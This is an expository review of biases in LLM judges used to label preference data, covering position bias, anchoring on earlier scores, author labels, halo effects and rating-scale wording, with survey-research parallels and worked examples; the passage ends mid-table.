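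Krosnick and Alwin argue that readers think more about early options, and that much of this thought goes into finding reasons to choose them. Satisficing should also favour early options, and the preference for them was indeed stronger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts thought about the one before, so the last option gets the most attention. Krosnick and Alwin therefore predicted that people would favour late options in lists they hear, but their experiment tested only a written list.

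Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, tested the prediction with 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. Each question had two options, and on average an option was chosen 2.19 percentage points more often when it came last. The later option had a statistically significant advantage in 19.2% of the experiments, and the earlier one in 1.8%. The effect was larger when the question was hard to understand or came after many other questions.

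### Which end of the list do models favour?

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) found that all nine models they tested chose the last answer option disproportionately often, whereas people reading a list favour early options. They gave the models questions from the World Values Survey and varied the wording and the answer options in ten ways, across more than 167,000 simulated interviews. These were opinion questions, so this bias may be weaker when a model compares two responses and one is plainly better.

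Other models have shown the opposite bias. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on a US census survey and found that they tended to choose the answer labelled "A", which normally comes first.

### Position bias in pairwise judging

In 2023, researchers found that swapping two responses could reverse a model judge's verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report that 25–50% of verdicts reversed in earlier studies. They then tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 on test sets including MT-Bench, which contains 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers. They presented each pair in both orders and measured how far the first response's win rate was from 0.5. Scores range from 0, for a judge with no overall preference for either position, to 0.5, for one that always picks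 the same position.

The median score was 0.045. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, at 0.002. The small Qwen 3 8B had the highest, at 0.192, even though it was almost perfectly consistent when given the same prompt again. For 16 of the judges, Norman and colleagues also report how often swapping the answers changed the verdict. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so judges that reason first may behave differently.

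The order of the answers affects newer judges less. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the responses in 439 pairs from preference datasets. They measured how often the swap changed a judge's verdict, then subtracted how often the verdict changed when they sent the same prompt twice. For five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference was at most 6 verdicts in 100. For two older OpenAI models, it was 37 and 21.

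The same experiment included eight *typed decision models*, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. All eight had a position bias, and the worst changed 24 verdicts in 100. Two of them are versions of Qwen3.8-27B, one of the five ordinary judges that showed almost no position bias. Lukassen and colleagues can't tell whether the bias returned because of the extra training, the lack of a written explanation or something else. A developer who switches to a cheaper judge therefore can't assume that position bias will stay low.

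A judge's preference for one position can also change with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a small score of 0.041 on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare summaries of news articles, its verdict changed with the order on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first in only one. It also leaned towards the last option in Huang's yes/no questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced on the summaries, choosing the second both times in 68 pairs and the first in 38.

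The direction of a model's position bias can reverse from one task to another. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini which of two texts was easier for students to read, and which of two student essays was better. When swapping the order changed its verdict, it had favoured the first text in 97% of cases on the reading question and in 3% on the essay question. Averaging over a dataset that mixes such tasks could make a judge appear to have no position bias.

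### Why close pairs change most

Brocai and Becker used texts that people had already rated, so they knew how far apart the ratings in each pair were. On the reading question, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict after the two texts switched places in 96% of the pairs with the widest gaps and 66% of those with the narrowest. The other five judges they tested showed the same pattern on both tasks.

As with Huang's yes/no questions, this is because a bias of fixed size matters most when the decision is close. If coming first adds b = 0.5 to a response's score in the Bradley-Terry model, the judge picks the first of two equally good responses with probability 0.62 instead of 0.5. A response that is better by three units wins with probability 0.97 when shown first and 0.92 when shown second.

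The probabilities from typed decision models fit this account. Lukassen and colleagues pooled most of their bias tests, including the one for position, and found that 30% of verdicts changed when the model had given its choice a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% when the probability was above 0.9.

The rate of changed verdicts is hard to interpret without knowing how similar in quality the paired answers were. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used 29 pairs chosen to be similar in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, because obvious differences would have made the judges look more consistent. This was a stress test, and a dataset with more varied responses would probably produce fewer conflicting verdicts.

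Brocai and Becker argue that bias on close pairs does little harm if the aim is to rank texts. Their most extreme judge, Gemma-3-4B, kept only 22% of its verdicts on the reading question when the texts were swapped, and always favoured the first text when its verdicts conflicted. But its ranking correlated with the teachers' ranking at 0.68, about the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%. Position bias is likely to matter more for preference labels, because a ranking pools many comparisons of the same text, whereas a preference dataset may contain each response only once. Close pairs are also common in preference data.

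### A list of scores is also a list of options

When a judge scores one response at a time, it chooses among scores, which its rubric often lists with a description of each. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat this list as a multiple-choice question. They tested six open-weight judges on four datasets, rearranging the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. For a five-point scale, this took ten orders, five running upwards from different starting points and five running downwards. Across these orders, a judge whose choices depended only on the descriptions would choose each position 20% of the time.

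On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Five of the six judges were least biased with three or five score levels and more biased with two or nine.

When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues ran 60 tests, one for each combination of judge and criterion, and found that the criterion's place in the list affected its score in 58 of them. The largest difference in average score between a criterion's best and worst positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

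Such shifts matter for preference labels only if they affect the two responses unequally, and Xu and colleagues found that they often do. In datasets with four responses per prompt, averaging scores over ten orders produced a different top response from the standard order on 15–41% of prompts. Some of these changes may come from ties, since a single order usually gives whole-number scores and averaging can separate responses that scored the same, but they would still change which response a developer picks as the winner.

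Averaging over several orders also brought the scores closer to human ratings, but mainly for strongly biased judges. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced set. Three orders gave about 70% of the improvement from ten, while asking ten times in the same order gave only 8% of it, so most of the benefit came from changing the order. When a developer uses only a few orders, it makes sense to score both responses under the same ones, because otherwise the order may raise one response's score and not the other's.

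### Instructions and random order

Telling the judge to ignore the order is the simplest remedy, but Xu and colleagues found that it reduced the average strength of the position preference by only 1%. Adding worked examples of a low and a high score reduced it by about a third. Lukassen and colleagues included an instruction to ignore the order in every prompt, and all eight typed decision models still had a position bias.

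Randomising the order of responses adds no expense and prevents the worst outcome, in which one source's responses always occupy the favoured position. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports that, when five responses were ranked, a response came first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time depending on its position, compared with 20% if position had no effect. The researchers then randomised the order separately for every call to a judge.

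Krosnick and Alwin pointed out that randomizing the order of answers in a survey turns the order effect into random error across the sample, but leaves each individual answer distorted. In the example with b = 0.5, a judge still picks the first of two equal responses 62% of the time. A reward model can average out much of this noise over many pairs.

A developer who records which response came first can also estimate the size of the position bias. *DIAL* (2026) describes adding a term for display order to the Bradley-Terry model to separate the advantage of a position from the quality of the responses. This works only if the order varies. If the new policy's response always comes first, the developer can't tell a better policy from a favoured position. A single term may also be too simple for a judge like GPT-5.4-mini, whose position bias reverses between tasks.

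### Asking in both orders and averaging

Asking in both orders corrects each label separately. When Lukassen and colleagues averaged the typed decision models' probabilities over the two orders, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. The gain is modest because averaging removes the effect of order but doesn't help the judge tell which response is better. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues randomised the order of survey options, the answers became nearly uniform, as if the models had no underlying preference.

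The main cost is a second query for every pair. Lukassen and colleagues paid $0.31 per thousand judgments with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $7.28 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. At those prices, asking again about 100,000 pairs would add about $31 with Haiku or $728 with Sonnet.

A developer could instead train the judge to be consistent. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that rewards a judge both for being correct and for giving the same verdict in both orders. The reward for correctness is needed because a judge that always chose the longer response would be consistent whether or not that response was better.

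### When the two verdicts conflict

Many judges return only a verdict, so there are no probabilities to average. If such a judge picks A in one order and B in the other, the developer can record a tie, [0.5, 0.5], which is the average of the two verdicts. When probabilities are available, averaging them preserves more information. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A is first and 0.45 when it is second. The verdicts conflict and would produce a tie, but the average probability is 0.70 for A.

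Training a reward model on a tie pulls its scores for the two responses together. That is reasonable if the responses are close in quality, but a strongly biased judge also produces ties when they differ in quality. Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict in 54% of the pairs with the widest gaps in reading difficulty. Recording these as ties would train a reward model to treat texts of very different difficulty as about equally easy to read.

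The other common choice is to discard conflicting pairs. Standard DPO needs a winner and a loser, so a developer who uses it may drop ties anyway. In the following invented example, a judge gives conflicting verdicts on 200 of 1,000 pairs.

| Difference in quality | Pairs at the start | Conflicting, discarded | Pairs kept | Share at the start | Share after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 400 | 150 | 250 | 40% | 31% |
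| Moderate | 300 | 40 | 260 | 30% | 33% |
| Large | 300 | 10 | 290 | 30% | 36% |

Close pairs make up three-quarters of the discarded pairs but only 40% of the original data. Discarding them removes many of the examples from which the reward model could have learned fine distinctions, and it makes the judge look more decisive than it is.

Surveys have the same problem with item nonresponse, where respondents skip some of the questions. Krosnick and Alwin left out the 8.3% of respondents who had not given complete answers about the thirteen qualities. These people had less education and smaller vocabularies than the rest, so they belonged to the group most sensitive to order. Removing them changed the sample's makeup as well as its size.

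Discarding also exaggerates the differences that remain. Suppose again that A leads by one unit and the first position is worth b = 0.5, so the judge picks A with probability 0.82 in one order and 0.62 in the other. If the two verdicts are independent, both favour A with probability 0.82 × 0.62 = 0.51, and both favour B with probability 0.18 × 0.38 = 0.07. Among the pairs that survive, A wins 88% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose it 73% of the time. In general, if d is the true gap, the odds in favour of A among the surviving pairs are

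e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d).

Discarding removes the bias because the position advantage b cancels out, but the reward model then learns a gap of 2d instead of d. Doubling every gap leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged but gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Some evidence favours dropping close pairs. When Brocai and Becker excluded essay pairs that people had scored equally, the judges' rankings correlated slightly better with the human scores, by 0.01 to 0.06. However, they were ranking essays, and they chose which pairs to exclude by the human scores, not by whether the judge had given conflicting answers. For training, discarding pairs is easiest to defend when one response is objectively correct and a conflict suggests that the judge couldn't identify it.

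### Tie options and "don't know"

A developer can also let the judge itself declare a tie. Survey designers similarly have to decide whether to offer "don't know" or "no opinion". Some argue that this option takes the pressure off people who would otherwise invent an opinion, while others argue that it lets people who do have one easily avoid working it out.

Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, compared these views in nine experiments. The "no opinion" option attracted mostly people with less education, people who put little effort into answering, and people late in a long questionnaire. Leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time, so Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering it may lose some meaningful opinions. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) reports that this conclusion became the conventional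 wisdom and argues for reassessing it, while accepting that some respondents use the option to save effort.

A tie option could similarly let a judge avoid close decisions it could have made. But a tie and a "don't know" mean different things. A label of [0.5, 0.5] is justified if the judge has checked two proofs and found them equally good, but no label is justified if it can't follow either one. A prompt that offers only "tie" gives the judge no way to distinguish these cases.

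Even a justified tie may mean that two texts are too close to call rather than equal. Brocai and Becker treated conflicting verdicts as ties and checked groups of three texts for inconsistencies. By far the most common was that A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This needn't be a mistake, because two differences that are each too small to detect can add up to one that is detectable.

A developer can test whether a tie option hides real preferences by taking the pairs the judge called ties and presenting them again without that option, in both orders. If the judge mostly picks whichever response is in a certain position, it had little basis for choosing, and the ties were reasonable. If it mostly picks the same response in both orders, it had a preference that the ties hid, although that preference may be for something irrelevant, such as length.

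## Do earlier scores and surrounding text pull the label?

A judge's prompt often contains more than the task, the responses and the rubric. It may also include a score from an earlier round, a note about who wrote a response, or the verdict the judge has just given on another criterion. *Anchoring* is the pull of a previously seen number or verdict on a new judgment. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known demonstration in people. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, then asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. The usual explanation is that people start from the number they have seen and adjust too little.

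An earlier question can also affect a later answer. In an experiment in the late 1940s, Hyman and Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to report the news as they saw it, and whether the Soviet Union should do the same for American reporters. People were much more willing to admit Communist reporters if the question about American reporters came first, because they found it harder to refuse access they had just claimed for American reporters.

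Early tests of anchoring in language models used estimation questions like Tversky and Kahneman's. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o usually gave higher answers after a high numerical hint than after a low one. A judge, by contrast, is given the text it has to score, so it could ignore the earlier number.

### Scoring the same text with and without an earlier score

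Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether judges ignore it. They used 20 fixed texts, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 wrote them to be competent but not exceptional. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

Every judge scored every text under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. In the second, it also described the answer as a revision. In the third, it added an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random from between 0 and 3.99, so it was unrelated to the text's quality. The prior score was always below the pass mark, as it would be in a revision loop where only rejected drafts are scored again. The experiment used eight judges, four temperature settings (which control how random a model's output is) and 100 repeats.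 Of its 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in the third condition than in the first.

| Judge | Change in average score (0–5 scale) | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
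| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The repeats make each text's average precise, but with only 20 texts, the 95% interval for Claude's change is still wide, from −1.14 to −0.25. The average effect was close to zero on code review and largest on factual answers, at −0.34, so having a correct answer did not keep scores from changing here. Scores also fell when they had started further from the top of the scale. Among the 60 combinations of judge and text with an original average between 3 and 4.5, 50 fell, and the average change was −0.23.

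All eight judges are old by the standards of late 2026. Position bias is smaller in newer judges, and anchoring may be too, but nobody has repeated this experiment on them.

If both responses in a pair carry the same earlier score, much of the shift should cancel out when the developer compares them. The risk is greatest when only one response has an earlier score. Suppose a judge would give a first draft 3.6 and its revision 4.1. If the prompt for the revision mentions an earlier failing score, and this lowers the judge's rating by 0.7 points, the revision gets 3.4 and the worse draft becomes the preferred response.

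### A step or a slope?

If judges started from the earlier score and adjusted too little, a lower earlier score would lead to a lower new score. Suppose a judge's final score is 80% the score it would give without seeing the earlier one and 20% the earlier score. A text it would otherwise give 4.5 would then get 3.8 after an earlier score of 1 and about 4.4 after a 3.9. In a threshold response, by contrast, any failing earlier score would lower the new score by the same amount.

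Kapetanovic and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on a single piece of creative writing, adding notes that gave an earlier score of 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. The average score fell from 5.00 without notes to 4.36 with them. The probability the model assigned to the digit "5" fell from 0.93 to zero, and that of "4" rose from 0.07 to one. These probabilities were almost the same whether the earlier score was 1 or 3.9, which looks like a threshold effect. One possible reason is that every earlier score was below the pass mark, so each one signalled a rejection. Earlier scores above 4 would have tested this, but the experiment didn't include any.

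However, the digit probabilities can miss a proportional pull. GPT-4.1 must have been giving decimal scores, since they averaged 4.36 with almost no chance of a "5", and a move from 4.2 to 4.7 would leave the first digit unchanged.

When GPT-4.1 scored a summary about relativity, the pull did appear proportional, with its score rising by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. A straight line through these results gives a new score of about 3.4 for an earlier score of 1, and about 4.2 for an earlier score of 3.9, close to the 4.25 that GPT-4.1 gave without any notes. Of the three Llama models, the smallest partly repeated the threshold pattern and the other two barely responded. The evidence for a threshold therefore comes mainly from one judge scoring one text.

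The design also can't show that the earlier score itself caused the fall, because the third prompt differs from the second in its attempt number and layout too. On the creative writing text, calling the answer a revision lowered the average by 0.20, and the rest of the notes lowered it by another 0.44. To measure how much of the 0.44 came from the score, researchers would need a prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant number in place of the score.

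The judges also had no information showing that the scores were random. A human examiner who heard that a colleague had failed an essay might reasonably look harder for faults. The experiment shows that the judges' scores depended on earlier ones and so were not separate pieces of evidence, but it doesn't show that the judges were unreasonable.

### When the earlier verdict is a category

Kapetanovic and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 relabel 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had classified each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had labelled about half of them wrongly.

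On the 222 messages the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 found the right label 21.6% of the time without any notes and 11.3% of the time when the prompt included the wrong label. Describing the task as a revision, without giving the label, made little difference (23.0%). When the researchers attached a random wrong label to each of the other 219 messages, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages GPT-4.1 had labelled correctly without the notes, it switched 17 to the wrong label it had been shown.

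General harshness towards rejected work would not explain these results, because the answers moved towards the particular label in the prompt. These results also apply more directly to pairwise judging than the numerical results do. "B is better" is itself a category, and an earlier verdict for B favours one response over the other, so its effect does not cancel out as a shift shared by both scores would.

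### Asking the judge to reason, or to ignore the score

Two simple changes to the prompt gave mixed results. One told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion separately before scoring, and the other told it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. On the summary about relativity, the notes lowered the score by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with the instruction to analyse each criterion separately, and 0.46 with the instruction to disregard the notes.

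With the warning, GPT-4.1's new score no longer rose with the earlier one, but it was still lower than without the notes. A developer who compared only high and low earlier scores would have concluded that the warning worked, so the test also needs a condition with no earlier score.

The warning worked better on the compliance messages. On messages the old classifier had labelled correctly, accuracy with the warning was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included the wrong label. With step-by-step reasoning, the wrong label still lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. On messages the classifier had labelled wrongly, including its label still reduced the share that GPT-4.1 corrected, from 29.7% to 22.5% with the warning and from 36.9% to 22.5% with reasoning. Deleting the earlier verdict from the prompt takes less compute than adding either instruction, and the model then has no earlier label to ignore.

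### Labels that name the author

A note about who wrote a response can also change its score. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports an experiment designed to separate this effect from any preference for a familiar writing style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose sets of 20 story ideas from a shared pool of 200 prewritten ones, so the sets contained none of the models' own writing. The same models then scored the sets from 1 to 7. The prompt described each set as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and each description was false half the time.

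Sets labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average than the same sets labelled as another model's. Which model had actually chosen the set made no detectable difference. All ten judges favoured sets labelled as their own. Compared with their scores when there was no label, six judges scored sets labelled as their own higher and sets labelled as another model's lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mainly raised scores for sets labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others.

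When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The simplest precaution is to remove author labels before judging. This matters most when a model compares its own draft with another model's, because the two would then carry different labels.

Other models' answers can shift scores too, and the direction depends on the judge. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six judges score the same answers with and without including six other replies to the same question in the prompt. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher scores when all six replies were correct and lower scores when all six were wrong. Four judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B's scores hardly changed. A correction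 calculated for one judge could therefore make another judge's scores worse.

### When one question follows another

Survey researchers have found an unexpected regularity in how question order affects people's answers. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) illustrates it with a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. When the Clinton question came first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 60% for Gore. When the Gore question came first, 68% said yes for Gore and 57% for Clinton. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points among answers to the first question, but only 3 points among answers to the second.

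Despite these shifts, the share of people who said yes for one man and no for the other was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. The QQ equality (for "quantum question", because it comes from a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement) states that these two shares should match:

q = P(the answers differ, A first) − P(the answers differ, B first) = 0.

It held approximately in 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys.

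The equality does not require anything quantum. Suppose that a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. If p_A and p_B are the chances of "yes" when each question comes first, the two answers differ with probability

(1 − r) × [p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A)].

Swapping A and B leaves this unchanged, so q is zero. With r = 0.4 and the poll's first-position figures of 50% and 68%, the rule gives 57% for Clinton and 61% for Gore in second position, close to the real results. The rule is too simple to describe real voters, since it predicts 30% of people would answer the two questions differently. But it shows that answers can satisfy the equality without revealing how people arrived at them.

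Kang applied the test to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using 18 pairs of questions taken mostly from old surveys. The model answered the second question with the first question and its answer still in the conversation, and Kang read the probabilities of the answers directly. Question order often had a large effect. In one pair, moving a question from first to second place raised the probability of "yes" by 99 percentage points. But in 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one of the two answers a probability above 99% in most measurements.

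The test is uninformative when a model's answers are nearly certain. If a model is certain of every answer, its two answers either always differ or never differ in a given order, so q can only be −1, 0 or 1. Suppose it answers "yes" to both questions in one order and "no" to both in the other. Changing the order reverses both answers, but they still match each other in each order, so q is 0 and the model passes. If changing the order reverses only one answer, q is 1 or −1, which confirms an already obvious change without explaining it.

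The letters assigned to the answers also affected the result. When Kang swapped the "A" and "B" labels on the options, the test outcome changed for 4 of 13 pairs, and in one of the other pairs q moved from −0.56 to +0.92. These results come from one small model and mostly from survey questions. For a judge that gives near-certain verdicts, a developer would learn more by presenting two criteria in both orders and counting how many verdicts change.

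### Where anchors enter a labelling run

The most common source of anchors is probably the judge's own reply. When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria, the model generates each score with its earlier scores already in the context. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 scored four qualities of a summary in one reply, a high score on one quality was followed by higher scores on the next, strongly enough to make the scores less accurate. This may partly explain Xu and colleagues' finding that a criterion's place in the list affected its score.

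Scores given together can also share a general impression of the text, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. It matters because a rubric with several criteria is supposed to average out mistakes. Suppose a judge scores five criteria, each with a random error of variance σ². If the errors are independent, the total has an error variance of 5σ². If every pair of errors has a correlation ρ, it becomes

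5σ² + 20ρσ².

With ρ = 0.5, the variance of the total is 15σ², three times what it would be if the five scores were uncorrelated. Much of the total is then a single impression counted five times, even though it appears to rest on five judgments.

Revision loops introduce anchors when a record of earlier attempts stays with the draft. Suppose a judge would pass 60% of revised drafts without the record but only 38% with it, a drop similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. If every attempt has the same chance of passing, a draft would need an average of 2.6 attempts instead of 1.7.

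Verdicts can also pass from one judge to another, as when a cheap judge labels everything and a stronger one reviews the uncertain cases. Suppose both judges' scores equal the true quality plus an independent error of variance σ², but the second judge moves a fraction w of the way towards the first judge's score. The average of the two scores then has an error variance of

σ²(1 + w²)/2.

With w = 0.5, this is 25% higher than for two independent judges, because the first judge's error now counts in both scores. The gap between the two judges is only half as large, so the developer would see closer agreement even though the labels are less accurate.

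Some anchors are deliberate. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a method in which a developer adds a scored example to set the judge's scale.

### Asking each question separately

To keep one question from affecting another, survey researchers usually put other questions in between or give the two to different people. A developer can score each criterion in a separate call, so the judge never sees its other scores.

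In part of a larger study of 12 judges, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that scoring each dimension of student essays in a separate call halved the halo effect. In the example with five criteria, lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.25 would reduce the error variance from 15σ² to 10σ², still twice what independent errors would give. Some halo probably remains because the judge reads the whole essay in every call and can form the same general impression each time. Sunkavalli found no convincing evidence that the models' halo was stronger than that of trained human raters.

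Judging each criterion in a separate call increases the cost by less than it increases the number of requests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares one call per criterion with one call for the whole rubric, using three inexpensive judges on nine datasets. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for two of the judges, rising from $1.01 to $1.84 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from $11.52 to $20.59 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers think this is mainly because a judge uses tokens to work through each criterion either way. For Luna, the provider also charged less for the instructions repeated at the start of each call. Splitting long rubrics increased the cost more, up to 2.5 times the single-call cost for Gemini on one set of dialogues.

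The gain in accuracy is much less certain. Of the 27 comparisons, 23 showed no clear difference. Separate calls were 5.3 points more accurate for Luna on answers to everyday questions and 4.5 points more accurate for Gemini on assistant replies. A single call was about 6 points more accurate for both judges on essays by language learners, and these two differences have the strongest statistical support. Switching between separate calls and a single call still changed 12% to 24% of individual verdicts, depending on the judge, which is more than would change from repeating the same prompt.

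Human raters show halo effects too. If a general impression influences their scores on every criterion, a judge with a similar halo may agree with them more often, which would make scoring all the criteria in a single call look better than it is. Separate calls are therefore easier to justify when a developer needs the criteria to be independent, for example to find out which one decided a preference, than when only the total matters.

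A new call doesn't help if the developer copies the old score into it. In a revision loop, the judge may need some of the history to check whether the writer made the requested changes. Guerra and colleagues suggest first having the judge rate an answer without the surrounding discussion, then reporting whether the discussion changes the rating. A developer could use one call to score the draft without its history and another to check it against the requested changes. Only the score from the first call would go into the preference label.

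## How much do the wording of the question and the rating scale matter?

Forbidding something means the same as not allowing it, but people answer questions about the two differently. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe split-ballot experiments in which interviewers asked some Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should allow them. Many more people said "no" to allowing the speeches than said "yes" to forbidding them. Acquiescence, the tendency to say "yes", can't explain this gap because it would push the answers the other way. A common explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsher, so people who mildly dislike such speeches are reluctant to say they should be forbidden.

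Small wording changes seem to affect language models less. Replacing words with near-synonyms left most answers unchanged in tests by Kamal and colleagues, and prompt wording explained very little of the variance in the safety-benchmark study. But developers usually make larger changes, such as adding a criterion or defining a term, and these can alter verdicts much more.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* reports how judges' accuracy changed when researchers added one sentence to the prompt. Judges scored four responses to each of 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges and reward models, and were right only if they scored the best response above the other three. For mathematics questions, the added sentence told the judge to focus on valid reasoning and an accurate final answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy on these questions rose from 61% to 73%, while Claude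 Sonnet 4.6's fell from 75% to 68%. When the researchers averaged eight scores per response from each judge, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 4 points with the added sentence and Claude's fell by almost 14. There were only 183 mathematics questions, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the largest probably isn't. Across all subjects, the added sentences improved both judges' accuracy, so a developer who checked only the overall accuracy would have missed Claude's loss.

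### Same definitions, different task designs

Reiter and colleagues kept the definitions fixed and changed the structure of the task instead. Their models' labels for the same tweets changed more between task designs than between repeated runs of one design. To see how many labels changed, it helps to have the formula for kappa (κ), their measure of agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

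Suppose a model calls 75% of tweets offensive under each of two designs. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, they would still match on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of tweets. With that baseline, the median κ of 0.91 for repeated runs of one design means the labels match on about 97% of tweets, and the median κ of 0.76 for different designs means they match on about 91%.

These differences can shift an estimate considerably. With a random sample of 3,000 tweets, the estimated share of offensive tweets has a margin of error of ±1.5 percentage points from sampling alone. When Reiter and colleagues included the variation between task designs, the margin grew to ±11.1 points, about the same as for a random sample of 52 tweets if design had no effect. Labelling more tweets under the same design would not reduce this extra uncertainty. Estimates also varied by model. On average, GPT-5.4 labelled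 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech, and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

The models were more sensitive to task design than people were, but half of the designs given to the models also asked for confidence scores, and none of those given to people did. Across the models' remaining designs, the standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 for people. The models therefore varied 1.4 times as much as people on offensive language and 1.9 times as much on hate speech, although the two sets of designs still differed in other ways.

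The effect of question format on people's labels did not predict its effect on the models' labels. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but raised the models' share by 2.7 points when the offensive-language question came first. Among the models, presenting tweets in batches of six raised the rate of hate-speech labels for three and lowered it for four.

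All of this evidence comes from classification, and Reiter and colleagues did not train a model on the labels. A shift that affected both responses in a pair equally would not change which one is preferred, but GPT-5.4's results give some reason to doubt that the shifts are equal. No single design choice changed its overall share of offensive labels by more than about 2 points, yet 14.3% of tweets received different labels under different designs, so many of these changes must have gone in opposite directions and cancelled out in the total.

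### Making 1 the best score

A rating scale adds another arbitrary choice, because a rubric can define either 5 or 1 as "excellent". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether this choice affects a judge's scores. Xu and colleagues had rearranged the list of scores while leaving each number attached to its description. Kim and colleagues instead attached the descriptions to the opposite numbers, so that a judge who followed the descriptions would give an excellent response 5 on the ordinary scale and 1 on the reversed one. To compare the two, they converted each reversed score back:

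converted score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score.

On a five-point scale, this is 6 minus the reversed score, so a 1 becomes a 5. *Flip agreement* is the share of responses whose ordinary score equals their converted score. But a judge may also change its score when it receives exactly the same prompt again, even at the least random setting. The researchers therefore measured *repeat agreement*, the share of responses that received the same score in two runs on the ordinary scale. The difference,

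repeat agreement − flip agreement,

estimates how much additional disagreement comes from reversing the scale. On a set of news summaries, four of their seven judges gave these results:

| Judge | Repeat agreement | Flip agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
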